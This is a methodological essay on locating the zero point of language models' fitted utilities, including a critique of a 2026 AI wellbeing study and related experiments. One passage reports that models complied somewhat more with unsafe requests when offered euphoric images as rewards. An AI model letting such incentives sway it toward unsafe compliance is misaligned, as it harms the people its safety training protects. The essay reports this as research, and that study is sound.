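Noise in the parts' utilities flattens the slope in a two-stage fit, an effect called attenuation. The fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by the share of the variance in the sums that is real rather than noise. If that share is 0.9, a true β of 0.8 comes out as 0.72.

When the sums are centred on 0, the intercept stays the same. In the earlier example with an intercept of 0.3 and a zero point of −0.5, the flattened slope gives z = 0.3/(1 − 1.44) = −0.68. A 10% error in β therefore moves z by 0.18, and collecting more bundles won't correct the error.

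This amount of noise is realistic. For a pool of n options, Mazeika and colleagues asked about roughly 2n log₂ n pairs. Mazeika recalled that utilities from this many pairs correlated at 0.90 to 0.97 with utilities from all possible pairs. If the utilities from all possible pairs were exact, and options were paired at random, the real share of the variance would be the square of the correlation, 0.81 to 0.94. In the example, the estimate of z would then be between −1.01 and −0.59.

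Attenuation pushes the estimate of z away from the centre of the data, but does not bias it if the pairs are centred on z. For example, with an average sum of −1, the same flattened slope gives an intercept of −0.5 + 0.72 = 0.22, and z = 0.22/(−0.44) = −0.5. This is another reason to balance the pool around the suspected zero, and to rebalance it if the first estimate is far from the centre.

The slope can also be corrected for noise by splitting the answers to each question into two halves and fitting all the utilities separately in each half. The first regression predicts the second half's bundle utilities from the first half's sums of the parts' utilities. The second regression predicts the second half's sums from the first half's sums. Noise flattens both slopes by the same factor, so dividing the first slope by the second gives β. A joint fit makes this correction largely unnecessary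 because it doesn't treat the parts' utilities as known.

### When β is close to 1/2

The table shows how quickly errors in z grow as β approaches 1/2. It assumes a true zero point of −0.5. The standard errors also assume 100 pairs with a scatter of 0.2, and the last column assumes sums centred on 0 and a slope that is 10% too low.

| True β | Standard error of z, pairs centred on z | Standard error of z, pairs 1 above z on average | Estimate of z if the slope is 10% too low |
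| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.63 |
| 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.07 | −0.68 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.22 | −1.25 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 5.00 |
| 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.31 |

At β = 0.55, the flattened slope is 0.495, now below 1/2, and the estimate jumps from −0.5 to 5. A researcher who saw only the new estimate would conclude that every option in the pool is bad.

Ordinary error bars can hide the problem. The usual approximation for a ratio, the Delta method, always gives a finite interval. Buchanan and Foster use it for their measure of risk aversion, which is also a ratio of two slopes, but recommend it only when the denominator isn't weak. Suppose the intercept is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02, β is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.03, and the two errors are independent. The Delta method then gives a 95% interval for z from −1.21 to 0.21.

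Fieller's method tests whether α − z₀(1 − 2β) differs significantly from 0 for each candidate zero point z₀, and keeps the candidates for which it doesn't. In this example, it keeps every value below −0.09 or above 2.70. The set of kept values is unbounded because the data are consistent with β = 1/2, and if β = 1/2 they don't determine z.

### Error bars and checks

Bundles that share an option aren't independent. In this design, each option appears in about seven bundles, so one badly measured option can bias all seven in the same direction. A bootstrap, which repeats the fit on randomly resampled data, should therefore resample options rather than bundles. Each repetition draws 60 options with replacement and weights each bundle by the product of the number of times each of its options was drawn. If one option in a pair was drawn twice and the other once, the pair gets a weight of 2. If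 either option wasn't drawn, the pair drops out. Resampling the answers to each question at the same time includes the noise from sampling those answers. The middle 95% of the estimates is more informative than their standard deviation, which a few extreme ratios can dominate.

Some bundles should be held out of the fit to test its predictions. The most important comparison is with averaging. If averaging predicts the held-out choices as well as the best rule does, the bundles contain no usable information about z, even if the fit produces a precise value. The test should also include the curved rules, because comparing only addition and averaging would miss diminishing returns.

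The whole analysis should also run on simulated answers from a model with known z and β. If it can't recover −0.5 from a simulated model with z = −0.5, its results for a real model mean little. Simulating a model that averages the utilities in a bundle is especially useful, because the correct result is then an interval for z that covers almost every value. Simulating answers under one rule and fitting another also helps, because a real model may not follow any of the rules.

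### A procedure to follow

1. Write about 100 options of similar length in one medium. Fit their utilities, and use a dozen pairs of equally good options to get a rough zero point. Keep 60 options, centred on it.
2. Build 120 pairs, 40 triples and 20 bundles of four from unrelated topics. Remove contradictions, and set aside 36 bundles for testing.
3. Simulate answers with z at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and β at 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Change the design if the analysis can't recover these values, except where β is 0.5.
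4. Ask the real questions in separate sessions, with both positions of the alternatives and balanced orders within bundles. At 2n log₂ n comparisons, the 240 singles and bundles need about 3,800, or 76,000 answers at 20 each. Read the log-odds instead wherever the model's probabilities are available.
5. Pair some options with themselves, some bundles with their own reordering, and some short options with longer versions.
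6. Run the add-one test with eight starting sets, from bad to good, and 15 additions to each. This takes 2,400 answers.
7. Fit free utilities to the singles and bundles together. Plot each pair's utility minus its parts' mean against that mean, and look for a curve or a flat line.
8. Fit each combination rule jointly with a lapse rate and a position term, and compare the predictions for the 36 held-out bundles. If averaging does as well as the others, report that the bundles don't determine z.
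9. Otherwise, resample the options and report the interval for z along with β. Check that the add-one test gives a compatible zero point, and call an option good or bad only if its sign is the same in at least 95% of the resamples.

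## The zero point in the Center for AI Safety's wellbeing study

If such a procedure works, it produces a list of options, each marked positive or negative. Ren and colleagues published such a list in 2026 and claimed that a zero point separates good experiences from bad ones. Their evidence for the order of the experiences is much stronger than their evidence for the position of the zero.

The options in the study are mostly conversations. According to Williams, the researchers generated transcripts in more than 300 categories. They collected retrospective comparisons of conversations, images and audio clips from a total of 56 models. They took the term "experienced utility" from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who used it for how good an experience is while it lasts, rather than how strongly someone would prefer it in advance. The choices were consistent enough for a Thurstonian fit,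 and larger models were more consistent than smaller ones.

A Center for AI Safety newsletter describes the signed utilities as covering both past and future experiences. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a blog guide to the paper, calls the utility of future experiences "decision utility" and notes that it agrees more closely with experienced utility and with the models' own ratings as models get larger.

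### How the researchers placed the zero

Williams mentions "a technique for locating an absolute zero point" and, separately, comparisons of bundles. Neither his description of the method nor the Center for AI Safety's summaries give the bundle prompt, the number and size of the bundles, the combination rule, how well it fits, or how much the zero point varies between models. These details matter, because any estimate of z from pairs has to assume some rule of the form

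m_AB = z + f(u_A, u_B)

in which two neutral options make a neutral pair. If the assumed f is wrong, the signs can be wrong too.

Suppose the researchers assumed addition, but the model follows the linear rule with weight β. The additive formula then gives

m_A + m_B − m_AB = z + (1 − β)(u_A + u_B)

With β = 0.8, a pair of good conversations worth 0.70 and 1.32 would put the estimated zero point 0.40 too high, and a pair of bad ones worth −1.33 and −1.63 would put it 0.59 too low. These errors cancel if good and bad options are in balance, so the additive formula can estimate the zero point quite well from such a pool even when addition is the wrong rule.

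The method does much worse if the model averages the utilities of the options in a bundle. With β = 1/2, the formula gives (m_A + m_B)/2, the mean of the pair, which averages out to the mean of the whole pool over many random pairs. The estimate of z would be precise, but each "signed" utility would only show how far an experience is above or below the average.

*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* argues that a mere ranking would have no natural zero, so finding one suggests that some experiences are actually bad for the model. That is right if the zero comes from the model's choices, but the additive formula would also produce a zero for a model that averages the values of the options in a bundle. Comparing the formula with averaging on held-out bundles, or estimating the zero by another method, would help distinguish these cases. Fortune (2026) reports that models have a clear boundary "for the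 most part", a qualification missing from the paper's abstract.

### The published signs

The *AI Wellbeing* site lists signed utilities for 18 categories of conversation but doesn't name the model, which is almost certainly Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter gives that model as the source of its signed wellbeing figure, and *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* attributes the list's highest and lowest utilities, +2.30 and −1.63, to it.

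The table also shows what the utilities would be if the true zero point were 0.2 higher or lower than the published one.

| Category | Published signed utility | If z were 0.2 higher | If z were 0.2 lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive personal reflection | 2.30 | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| Intellectual or creative work | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.52 |
| Writing good news | 1.09 | 0.89 | 1.29 |
| Giving life guidance | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.08 |
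| Providing therapy | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Coding and debugging | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Formatting data | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Legal and compliance tasks | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.33 |
| Handling nonsensical input | −0.04 | −0.24 | 0.16 |
| Writing bad news | −0.12 | −0.32 | 0.08 |
| Playing AI girlfriend or boyfriend | −0.29 | −0.49 | −0.09 |
| Doing tedious tasks | −0.33 | −0.53 | −0.13 |
| User makes a sexual request | −0.38 | −0.58 | −0.18 |
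| Assisting deception or fraud | −1.13 | −1.33 | −0.93 |
| Producing SEO slop | −1.17 | −1.37 | −0.97 |
| User makes violent threats | −1.33 | −1.53 | −1.13 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 | −1.54 | −1.14 |
| User attempting jailbreak | −1.63 | −1.83 | −1.43 |

(SEO slop is low-quality text written to rank well in search engines, and a jailbreak is an attempt to get around a model's safety training.)

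Raising the zero point by 0.2 would make legal tasks bad, while lowering it by 0.2 would make nonsensical input and writing bad news good. Lowering it by 0.4 would also make romantic role-play, tedious tasks and sexual requests good. The next category is 0.75 below the lowest of these, so the five worst categories stay negative unless the estimated zero point is too high by more than 1.1.

According to the site's summary, jailbreaking and tedious tasks both lower wellbeing, but the claim about tedious tasks is less secure. An error of 0.35 in z would overturn it, while the claim about jailbreaks would hold under almost any plausible error. The most surprising result in the newsletter is that Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks jailbreak attempts below finding out that a user is being physically abused, and this ranking doesn't depend on z.

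Oddly, the 18 numbers look almost exactly like a standardised list, with a mean of −0.005 and a standard deviation of 1.04. The selection may explain this, since 18 examples from more than 300 categories need not be typical, and whoever chose them may have wanted a balance of good and bad. The zero point may also happen to lie near the average experience. But the additive formula would also produce a mean of about zero if Gemini averages the parts of a bundle.

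Each model's mean signed utility over the full pool would help distinguish these explanations. If the zero point reflects each model's division between good and bad options, there is no reason for it to fall at the pool's mean in every model. If it comes from fitting an additive formula to models that average the options in a bundle, it should fall at the mean in every model.

### How the index depends on z

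The AI Wellbeing Index reduces all this to one number per model, the share of experiences in a fixed evaluation set that are not "confidently negative". The site compares eight models from four companies. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #72* ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest and xAI's Grok 4.20 highest among the frontier models. So the list of signed utilities above probably comes from the lowest-scoring of these models, and categories just below zero in that list could easily be above zero for others. Within each company's model family, the larger model scores lower than the smaller one.

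Let c be the distance below zero at which an experience counts as confidently negative. The index is then the share of experiences with

m ≥ z − c

Raising z has the same effect on the index as lowering c by the same amount. The site doesn't give c, but suppose it is 0.5 and the 18 categories are the whole evaluation set. Five are confidently negative, so the index is 13/18, or 72%. If z were 0.2 higher, tedious tasks and sexual requests would also be confidently negative, and the index would fall to 61%. If z were 0.2 lower, the index would stay at 72%, because no category lies between the old and new thresholds.

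Each model has its own fitted scale and zero point, so the error in z can differ between models, and two models with similar scores could swap places. The same shift in z for every model would raise or lower all the scores but might leave their order mostly intact.

Larger models may score lower partly because they are more consistent. A natural definition of "confidently negative" would be that at least 95% of an experience's draws in the Thurstonian model fall below zero, which requires u to be below −1.645σ. An experience with u = −0.4 meets this condition if σ is 0.2 (a threshold of −0.33) but not if σ is 0.4 (a threshold of −0.66). If larger models' consistency gives them smaller σ's, they would score lower than small models even with the same signed utilities. Repeating the comparison with the plain share of negative experiences, or with the mean signed utility, would show how much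 of the difference is due to confidence.

The index also gives weak evidence that z is not just the pool's mean. If it were, the index could differ between models only through the margin c or the shape of the pool, and the site reports a substantial spread between models. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* cites an index of 79.3% in one experiment, before the researchers added images designed to please the model. If z were at the mean of a bell-shaped pool, that score would require a margin of about 0.8 standard deviations. The evidence is weak because a margin of that size is large but not absurd.

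### Checks against ratings and behaviour

The researchers also asked models to rate how happy single experiences made them feel. The question, which Williams reproduces, uses a scale from 1 ("very unhappy") to 7 ("very happy"), with 4 labelled "neither happy nor unhappy". Across 42 models, the average correlation between these ratings and the fitted utilities was 0.47.

Like any correlation, this is evidence about the order and spacing of the experiences but not about z. The neutral midpoint could provide evidence about z, because an experience rated 4 should have a fitted utility close to the zero point. But a correlation of 0.47 is too weak to find that utility with any precision. Suppose a model's ratings average 5.3, and both ratings and utilities have a standard deviation of 1. Predicting utility from rating by regression puts the zero point at 0.47 × (4 − 5.3) = −0.61, measured from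 the average utility. Predicting rating from utility puts it at (4 − 5.3)/0.47 = −2.77. If the published list were on this scale, a zero point of −0.61 would make the five worst categories negative, while −2.77 would make none negative.

As a behavioural check, the researchers told models in a prompt at the start of the conversation that they could call a function named end_conversation() at any point, and that the conversation would otherwise continue normally. Models were more likely to call it in conversations with lower experienced utility. Williams calls the results mixed because the correlation was much stronger for some models than for others. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* adds that the effect was greater for larger models.

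Letting the model leave comes closer to testing z than the ratings do, because the model chooses between more of the conversation and none of it. A model that cared only about its own experience would leave when it expected the rest of the conversation to be below zero. Real models also have a strong habit of staying to help. If that habit adds h to the utility of staying, the model leaves only when the signed utility is below −h, so even perfect data would place the switch from staying to leaving at z − h. With h = 1, Gemini 3.1 Pro would leave conversations in the five worst categories but stay in the tedious ones, although both have negative signed utility.

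The reported statistic is again a correlation, which doesn't show where the zero is. To get evidence about its location, one would have to plot the rate of leaving against fitted utility and look for a bend near z. If the rate rises smoothly from the best conversations to the worst, any value of z fits equally well.

As an internal check, the researchers trained linear probes on twelve models with public weights. These are simple formulas that estimated the mean and standard deviation of each experience's utility from a model's internal activations. The probes predicted 82.9% of the models' preferences, compared with 84.6% for the utilities fitted directly to the choices. This supports the claim that the utilities reflect something inside the model before anyone asks it to compare experiences. The probes can't help determine z, though, because a linear probe normally includes a constant term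 that absorbs any shift of the scale.

Another check comes from the euphorics, which are texts, images and other inputs that the researchers optimised so that a model would prefer them in forced choices. Although the optimisation used only these choices, the site reports that euphorics also raised the models' self-reports and made their responses more positive. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, self-reports rose from 5.3 to 6.5, and the index rose from 79.3% to 96.3%.

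The measures move together when the researchers change one of them, which is stronger evidence of a shared cause than a correlation across conversations. The index's rise from 79.3% to 96.3% is harder to interpret. If the pool is bell-shaped, raising the utility of every experience by about one standard deviation would produce this rise, but so would lowering z by the same amount. To tell which happened, the researchers would need to estimate z separately with the euphoric image in the context.

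### Preferences, judgements and role-play

Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, questions what the utilities measure. He sets consciousness aside, as the researchers do, and asks whether language models have states that work like pleasure and displeasure. He grants that the study found something inside the models that can be positive or negative, comes in degrees and responds systematically to events. But he thinks several other states would fit the same description.

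The utilities could just be preferences, since a model may be disposed to pick one conversation over another without either being pleasant to it. They could also be value judgements, as when someone believes 10,000 deaths are worse than 1,000 without feeling anything. Or they could belong to a character the model plays, as an actor playing an injured man keeps track of the man's pain without being in pain.

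The study's design makes the role-play interpretation hard to rule out, because the models compared transcripts that the researchers had only formatted as if the models had taken part. A model could answer by working out how the assistant in each transcript would have felt. Williams also cites work at Anthropic by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who looked for internal representations of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that the model used the same representations for the assistant, users and characters in stories, and they found no separate set for the assistant's own emotions.

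Williams raises a similar problem for the stop button. Models learn during training which topics are inappropriate. If judging a conversation inappropriate makes a model both end it and report that it was sad, the two will correlate even if the model feels no displeasure. He proposes steering, which means adding the direction found by the probe to the model's activations while keeping the conversation the same. If the model then leaves more often, the content of the conversation can't explain the increase.

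Most of these objections don't affect where the zero point is. Preferences have a zero point, between what a model would rather have than not have and the reverse, but value judgements and fictional characters' feelings have zero points too, and these can be in different places. A doctor can think a patient's illness is terrible and still be glad to have had the consultation. On the published list, "user in crisis" has a signed utility of −1.34 and "providing therapy" has 0.75, although the two kinds of conversation must overlap a good deal. The first number may largely reflect how bad the user's situation is, and the second how good it is to help. Similarly, writing good news has a utility 1.21 higher than writing bad news, though the work is much the same. This isn't proof, because a person might also enjoy one more than the other, but it suggests that judgements about the content of a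 conversation affect its measured utility.

The zero point could depend on whether a bundle is read as the model taking part in both conversations or as both conversations having happened. One reason is that the user's misery counts in full only under the second reading.

The study already contains part of an answer to Williams. The researchers claim that models have functional wellbeing, not that they feel pleasure, and they treat the effect of euphorics on self-reports and sentiment as evidence that the measures share an underlying construct. This is a fair response to the suggestion that the forced choices are an isolated habit, but a weaker response to the suggestion that the model is role-playing, because a model that plays a delighted character will choose, rate and talk like one.

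Williams also complains that the study includes no action by which a model seeks more of a good experience. *AI "Euphorics" Experiments* describes one experiment that comes close. Over 100 rounds, a model chose among four unlabelled options that led to euphoric images, good natural images, poor natural images or dysphoric images (optimised to be as unwelcome as possible). Qwen 2.5 VL 72B chose the euphoric option 82% of the time, and two other models chose it 61% and 78% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The models learned to return to what they preferred, which is evidence beyond a verbal report. But they had to choose an option every round, so the experiment can't show whether any of the options was better than nothing.

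Causal evidence from other groups is mixed. Williams describes an experiment by Gilg and colleagues (2026), who found a direction that tracks a model's preferences between tasks. Steering along it changed the choices of Gemma-3-27B as predicted, but had no effect in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. Removing the direction from Gemma left its ordinary choices almost unchanged, so the direction is at most part of what determines the model's choices. However, *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) concludes from its survey that behaviour changes whenever researchers edit a welfare-related representation directly, often in ways that matter for safety.

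### Whether the utilities act as incentives

A model with real preferences might put more effort into tasks that lead to the outcomes it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices in four domains. Three domains covered lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth covered policy proposals. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, so the rankings were about as coherent as those in the earlier studies.

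The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident postmortems (reports on technical failures) and translations from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged each of the 8,400 pairs of entries in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes.

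To make sure the judges could detect better work, Zhou and Ackerman also varied things other than utility. The percentages below leave out ties.

| Comparison | Share of pairs won by the first version | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
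| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

High-utility outcomes had no clear effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the appeal for effort had a clear effect in 25 of them. So the models could write better when a prompt asked them to, and the judges could detect the improvement. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence that a model's preferences motivate it elsewhere.

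The comparison between high and low utilities uses only the order of the outcomes, so it is limited as a test of the zero point. Saving lives probably has positive utility for any model, whatever the people's religion or nationality, so both outcomes may have been above z in three of the four domains. A model that tried equally hard for any good outcome would show no difference between them.

The comparison probably crosses zero only for the harmful outcomes, and there models did write worse entries when winning would fund something harmful than when it would fund nothing. We would expect this if the sign of an outcome's utility matters more than its size. But Zhou and Ackerman chose these causes because training had probably taught models to reject them, not by fitted utility, so a learned reluctance to help with harm would explain the result just as well. A better test would estimate z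 for each model, choose outcomes at equal distances above and below it, avoid anything that resembles a forbidden request, and compare each outcome with no outcome.

The results also concern outcomes in the world, whereas the wellbeing study is about experiences. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that Ren and colleagues also tested experiences as incentives. While models handled unsafe requests, they presented euphoric images as a reward and dysphoric images as a threat, with neutral images as a control. Compliance was highest with the euphoric images and lowest with the dysphoric ones, but the effect was usually no more than 10 percentage points and in most cases below 5. In a joint ranking with text descriptions, the euphoric images ranked above 97% to 100% of the descriptions and the dysphoric images below 99% of them. If incentives that strong change behaviour by only a few points,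 the difference between a tedious task at −0.33 and a legal one at 0.13 would probably be too small to detect in a model's behaviour.

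## Finding a zero without bundles

Behaviour may be too coarse to check the sign of an option close to zero, but other questions could check it. Researchers can add an option that stands for "nothing", look for the border between gains and losses, or ask about the neutral point directly, as surveys do with people. None of these methods assumes a rule for how the utilities of options combine in a bundle, so averaging alone doesn't invalidate them. But each method defines zero differently, and its estimate should match the bundle estimate only where the two definitions coincide.

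### An option that stands for nothing

The simplest method adds a null option, such as "Nothing changes", to the pool and fits its utility along with the others. That fitted utility is the estimate of z, and an option counts as good if the model chooses it over the null option more than half the time. Like the add-one test, this comparison uses only the order of the utilities. But the sign of every option's utility depends on the null option, so it needs far more comparisons than an ordinary option.

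Under addition, the bundle formula gives w, the fitted utility of the background, which is the world as the model takes it to be. A null option gives the same number only if the model interprets it as a description of that background. Suppose w is −0.5 and the model expects the coming year to bring progress worth 0.4. If it interprets "Nothing changes" as ruling out that progress, the null option has a fitted utility of −0.9. "Medical research produces half as many new drugs as usual" might have a fitted utility of −0.7. This option is bad if the bundle estimate is the zero point, because the model expected a usual year, but good if the null option is, because some new drugs are better than none.

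| Wording | What a model might take it to mean | Where it would land |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Nothing changes." | Expected progress or decline stops | Below the background if the model expects progress, above it if it expects decline |
| "Events go on as you would expect." | The background itself | At the background |
| "You receive nothing." | A gift was possible and didn't come | Below the background |
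| "A leaf falls in a distant forest." | An event that affects nobody | At the background |

Researchers can also bundle the leaf with any option S to test whether the leaf is really neutral. They can't do this with "Nothing changes", because "Nothing changes, and you receive a kayak" is a contradiction. Adding a neutral leaf either keeps S's utility the same or, under the linear rule, moves it towards z. If adding the leaf raises the utility of good and bad options alike, the leaf has positive value for the model, and the leaf's fitted utility is above z.

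Null options are harder to write for past conversations. The forced-choice question that Williams quotes from the wellbeing study assumes the model has had two experiences, and a blank transcript might look like a malfunction. "No conversation takes place" would work better in a question about the future, but that question would measure what the model prefers in advance.

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg compared models' reported feelings with their choices, some of which included a null option. In a gambling task, models chose between a 50:50 gamble and a sure amount, which was "Guaranteed £0" in a third of the trials. In a stock-trading task, they could buy a stock that was equally likely to rise by one percentage or fall by another, or choose "Do not buy (0% change)". The table shows how often two models took the risk when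 both options had the same expected value. "Separately" means one question per prompt, "with history" means the prompt also contained earlier answers, and "together" means one prompt for the whole task.

| Model | Format | Gamble taken, gambling task | Stock bought, trading task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano | Separately | 14.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | With history | 20.4% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | Together | 44.0% | 0% |
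| Kimi K2.5 | Separately | 38.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | With history | 46.7% | 32.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Together | 38.9% | 0% |

All six rates are lower in the trading task. The wording may have contributed, since "Do not buy" describes staying out of a risk and "Guaranteed £0" describes an outcome. But the tasks also differed in other ways. The gambling rates include choices between a gamble and a sure win or loss, while in the trading task the alternative was always the null option.

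A null option that wins every tie could have a large or a tiny bonus. In the four trading rows with 0%, the models almost always bought when the expected value was positive, and the design allowed advantages as small as 0.05 percentage points. Any bonus for not buying was therefore very small and would hardly have moved the zero. By contrast, Llama 4 Maverick, which did only the gambling task, took the gamble in only 31.9% of the trials where gambling had the higher expected value. If this model favours £0 as much as it favours the other sure amounts, a null option would have too high a utility and would make many good options look bad.

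### The border between gains and losses

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people value outcomes as changes from a reference point. If x is the size of the change, its value is

v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

The exponent α sets the curvature, as γ does in the power rule. The loss-aversion parameter λ is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. When λ = 1, the function is the same signed power as in the power rule.

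Marks and Vollberg use α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), as benchmarks for people. A £10 gain is then worth 7.6 and a £10 loss is worth −17.1. Someone with these values who weights both outcomes of a 50:50 bet equally would risk £10 only for a prize of at least £25. A 2024 meta-analysis gives a slightly lower λ of 1.96.

Neither α nor λ determines where the border is, because v(0) is 0 whatever their values. The experimenter usually decides what counts as 0. Marks and Vollberg entered the printed amounts as x, so £0 and a 0% change were the reference points by assumption. When they used each model's reported feelings to predict its choices, they rescaled the feelings without centring them, which kept the value of £0 at 0.

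One could estimate the reference point instead. Let α = 0.5 and λ = 1, and suppose the model is offered a choice between £5 for certain and an even chance of £10 or nothing. If its reference point is £0, the sure £5 is worth √5, or 2.24, and the gamble is worth half of √10, or 1.58, so the model takes the sure £5. If it had expected £10 and that were its reference point, the sure £5 would be a loss worth −2.24 and the gamble would be worth −1.58, so it would take the gamble. The reference point is therefore near the amount at which the model switches from preferring gambles to avoiding them, or somewhat above it if λ is greater than 1.

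This test works only if the value function is curved (α ≠ 1) or has a kink at the reference point r (λ ≠ 1). If α and λ are both 1, the value of an amount y is y − r, and r cancels out of every choice between gambles. So r can't be estimated from those choices, just as the zero point can't be estimated from bundles when a model averages.

Marks and Vollberg's estimates show which models have such a bend. They tested nine chat models, each with 30 simulated participants per condition, and one base model (a model not trained to follow instructions). The models made choices and also rated how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). The table gives the exponents for gains and losses when the chat models answered each question separately.

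| Model | Exponents in choices (gains, losses) | λ in choices | Exponents in ratings (gains, losses) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97, 0.91 | 1.19 | 0.03, 0.13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.92, 0.89 | 1.08 | 0.11, 0.19 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65, 0.63 | 1.08 | 0.30, 0.27 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51, 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.16, 0.17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.44, 0.31 | 1.59 | 0.22, 0.37 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.39, 0.38 | 1.05 | 0.20, 0.17 |
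| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.34, 0.34 | 1.04 | 0.15, 0.35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27, 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.03, 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.22, 0.22 | 1.03 | 0.24, 0.15 |

Loss aversion is weak in nearly all of these language models, so the zero point would have to be located from the curvature. That looks feasible for Gemini 3 Flash or Kimi K2.5, but hard for Grok 4.3, whose choices follow an almost straight line. No choice model fitted Llama 4 Maverick well, so its λ of 1.59 is weak evidence of loss aversion.

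Ratings are much more curved than choices, but only when the model rates each outcome in a separate prompt. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the outcomes in one prompt, the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. The bend is a poor guide to the zero point because it depends so much on the prompt format.

In the trading task, the choices were too consistent to measure the difference in curvature between gains and losses. The two models each did the task in three formats, and in five of these six cases the fit predicted at least 99% of the choices. Marks and Vollberg label those estimates unidentified. The exception was Kimi K2.5 with its earlier ratings in the prompt, where the fit predicted 89.1% of the choices and the gain exponent exceeded the loss exponent by only 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.021.

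Three of the unidentified cases have exactly the same choices, and their estimated difference of 0.040 has an interval from 0.037 to 0.044. This interval is misleadingly narrow, because many parameter values fit the choices equally well. In all three cases, the model buys when the possible rise G is larger than the possible fall L. With the same exponent α for gains and losses, prospect theory predicts buying when G/L is greater than λ^(1/α). The closest unequal amounts in the design have a ratio of 10 to 9, so any α and λ for which λ^(1/α) is between 1 and 1.11 predict every choice. For example, α = 1 with λ = 1.05 fits as well as α = 0.3 with λ = 1.02. Allowing separate exponents for gains and losses enlarges the set of values that fit.

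The ratings suggest another problem with fixing the zero in advance. Eight of the nine chat models had a larger fitted scale for gains than for losses, which Marks and Vollberg call silicon gain amplification. Gemini 3 Flash rated small wins at about 38 and small losses at about −10, and large wins at about 50 and large losses at about −26. Because the fitted curve has to pass through 0 at £0, it can only represent this difference as a stronger response to gains. But the midpoint between wins and losses is about 14 for small amounts and 12 for large ones. A model that responds equally to gains and losses, from a baseline of about 13, would give much the same ratings. The match could be a coincidence, since large wins are at the top of the scale. A rating for £0 would help distinguish these explanations, but £0 wasn't among the 40 outcomes the models rated.

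The border between gains and losses should match the bundle estimate when the reference point is what the model would have without the option. Both methods then put the zero at £0, because adding £0 to any bundle changes nothing. They differ when the reference point is an expectation. A £30 payment is a loss to someone who expected £50, but adding it to a bundle with no other payment still brings in £30.

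### The neutral point in surveys of people

Researchers who survey people about their wellbeing face the same problem with a 0-to-10 scale. Charities and governments sometimes measure benefits in WELLBYs, where one WELLBY is a one-point rise on such a scale for one person for one year. WELLBYs are enough to compare two ways of improving lives, because the zero cancels out. To value a longer life, charities and governments also need the neutral point, which the Happier Lives Institute's *Comparability linearity and neutrality pilot report* defines as the level at which existing and not existing are equally valuable for someone.

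Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, give the example of someone whose life is saved and who then lives another 30 years at 7 out of 10. Leaving out discounting and the grief that others are spared, saving the life is worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 5, and (7 − 2) × 30 = 150 if it is 2.

Their review, also for the Happier Lives Institute (a non-profit that compares charities by their effects on wellbeing), collects eight estimates.

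| What the survey asked | Neutral point, 0–10 | Respondents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At what level is life worse than dying? | 0.56 | 70, Ghana and Kenya |
| When is life no longer worth living? | 1.26 | 79, UK |
| Time trade-offs between length and quality of life | 2.00 | 75, UK |
| Which policies that save people from dying are better? | 2.39 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| At what level would you rather be alive than dead? | 2.49 | 35, probably UK |
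| Which policies that save people from non-existence are better? | 2.54 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| Where is the balance between satisfied and dissatisfied? | 5.30 | 128, UK |
| What level is minimally acceptable for living an extra year? | 6.05 | 101, probably UK |

In the example, the lowest estimate makes the saved life worth 193 WELLBYs and the highest about 29. The mean of the eight is 2.82, or 2.58 when weighted by sample size. The weighted mean mostly reflects one research project, whose two policy questions carry 88% of the weight. Neither mean is an answer to any of the questions in the table, so Dupret and Plant sensibly recommend showing how conclusions change with the neutral point. They also advise against relying on the 2.00 cited in the UK Treasury's guidance, since it comes from a small, unavailable study whose questions weren't about a wellbeing scale.

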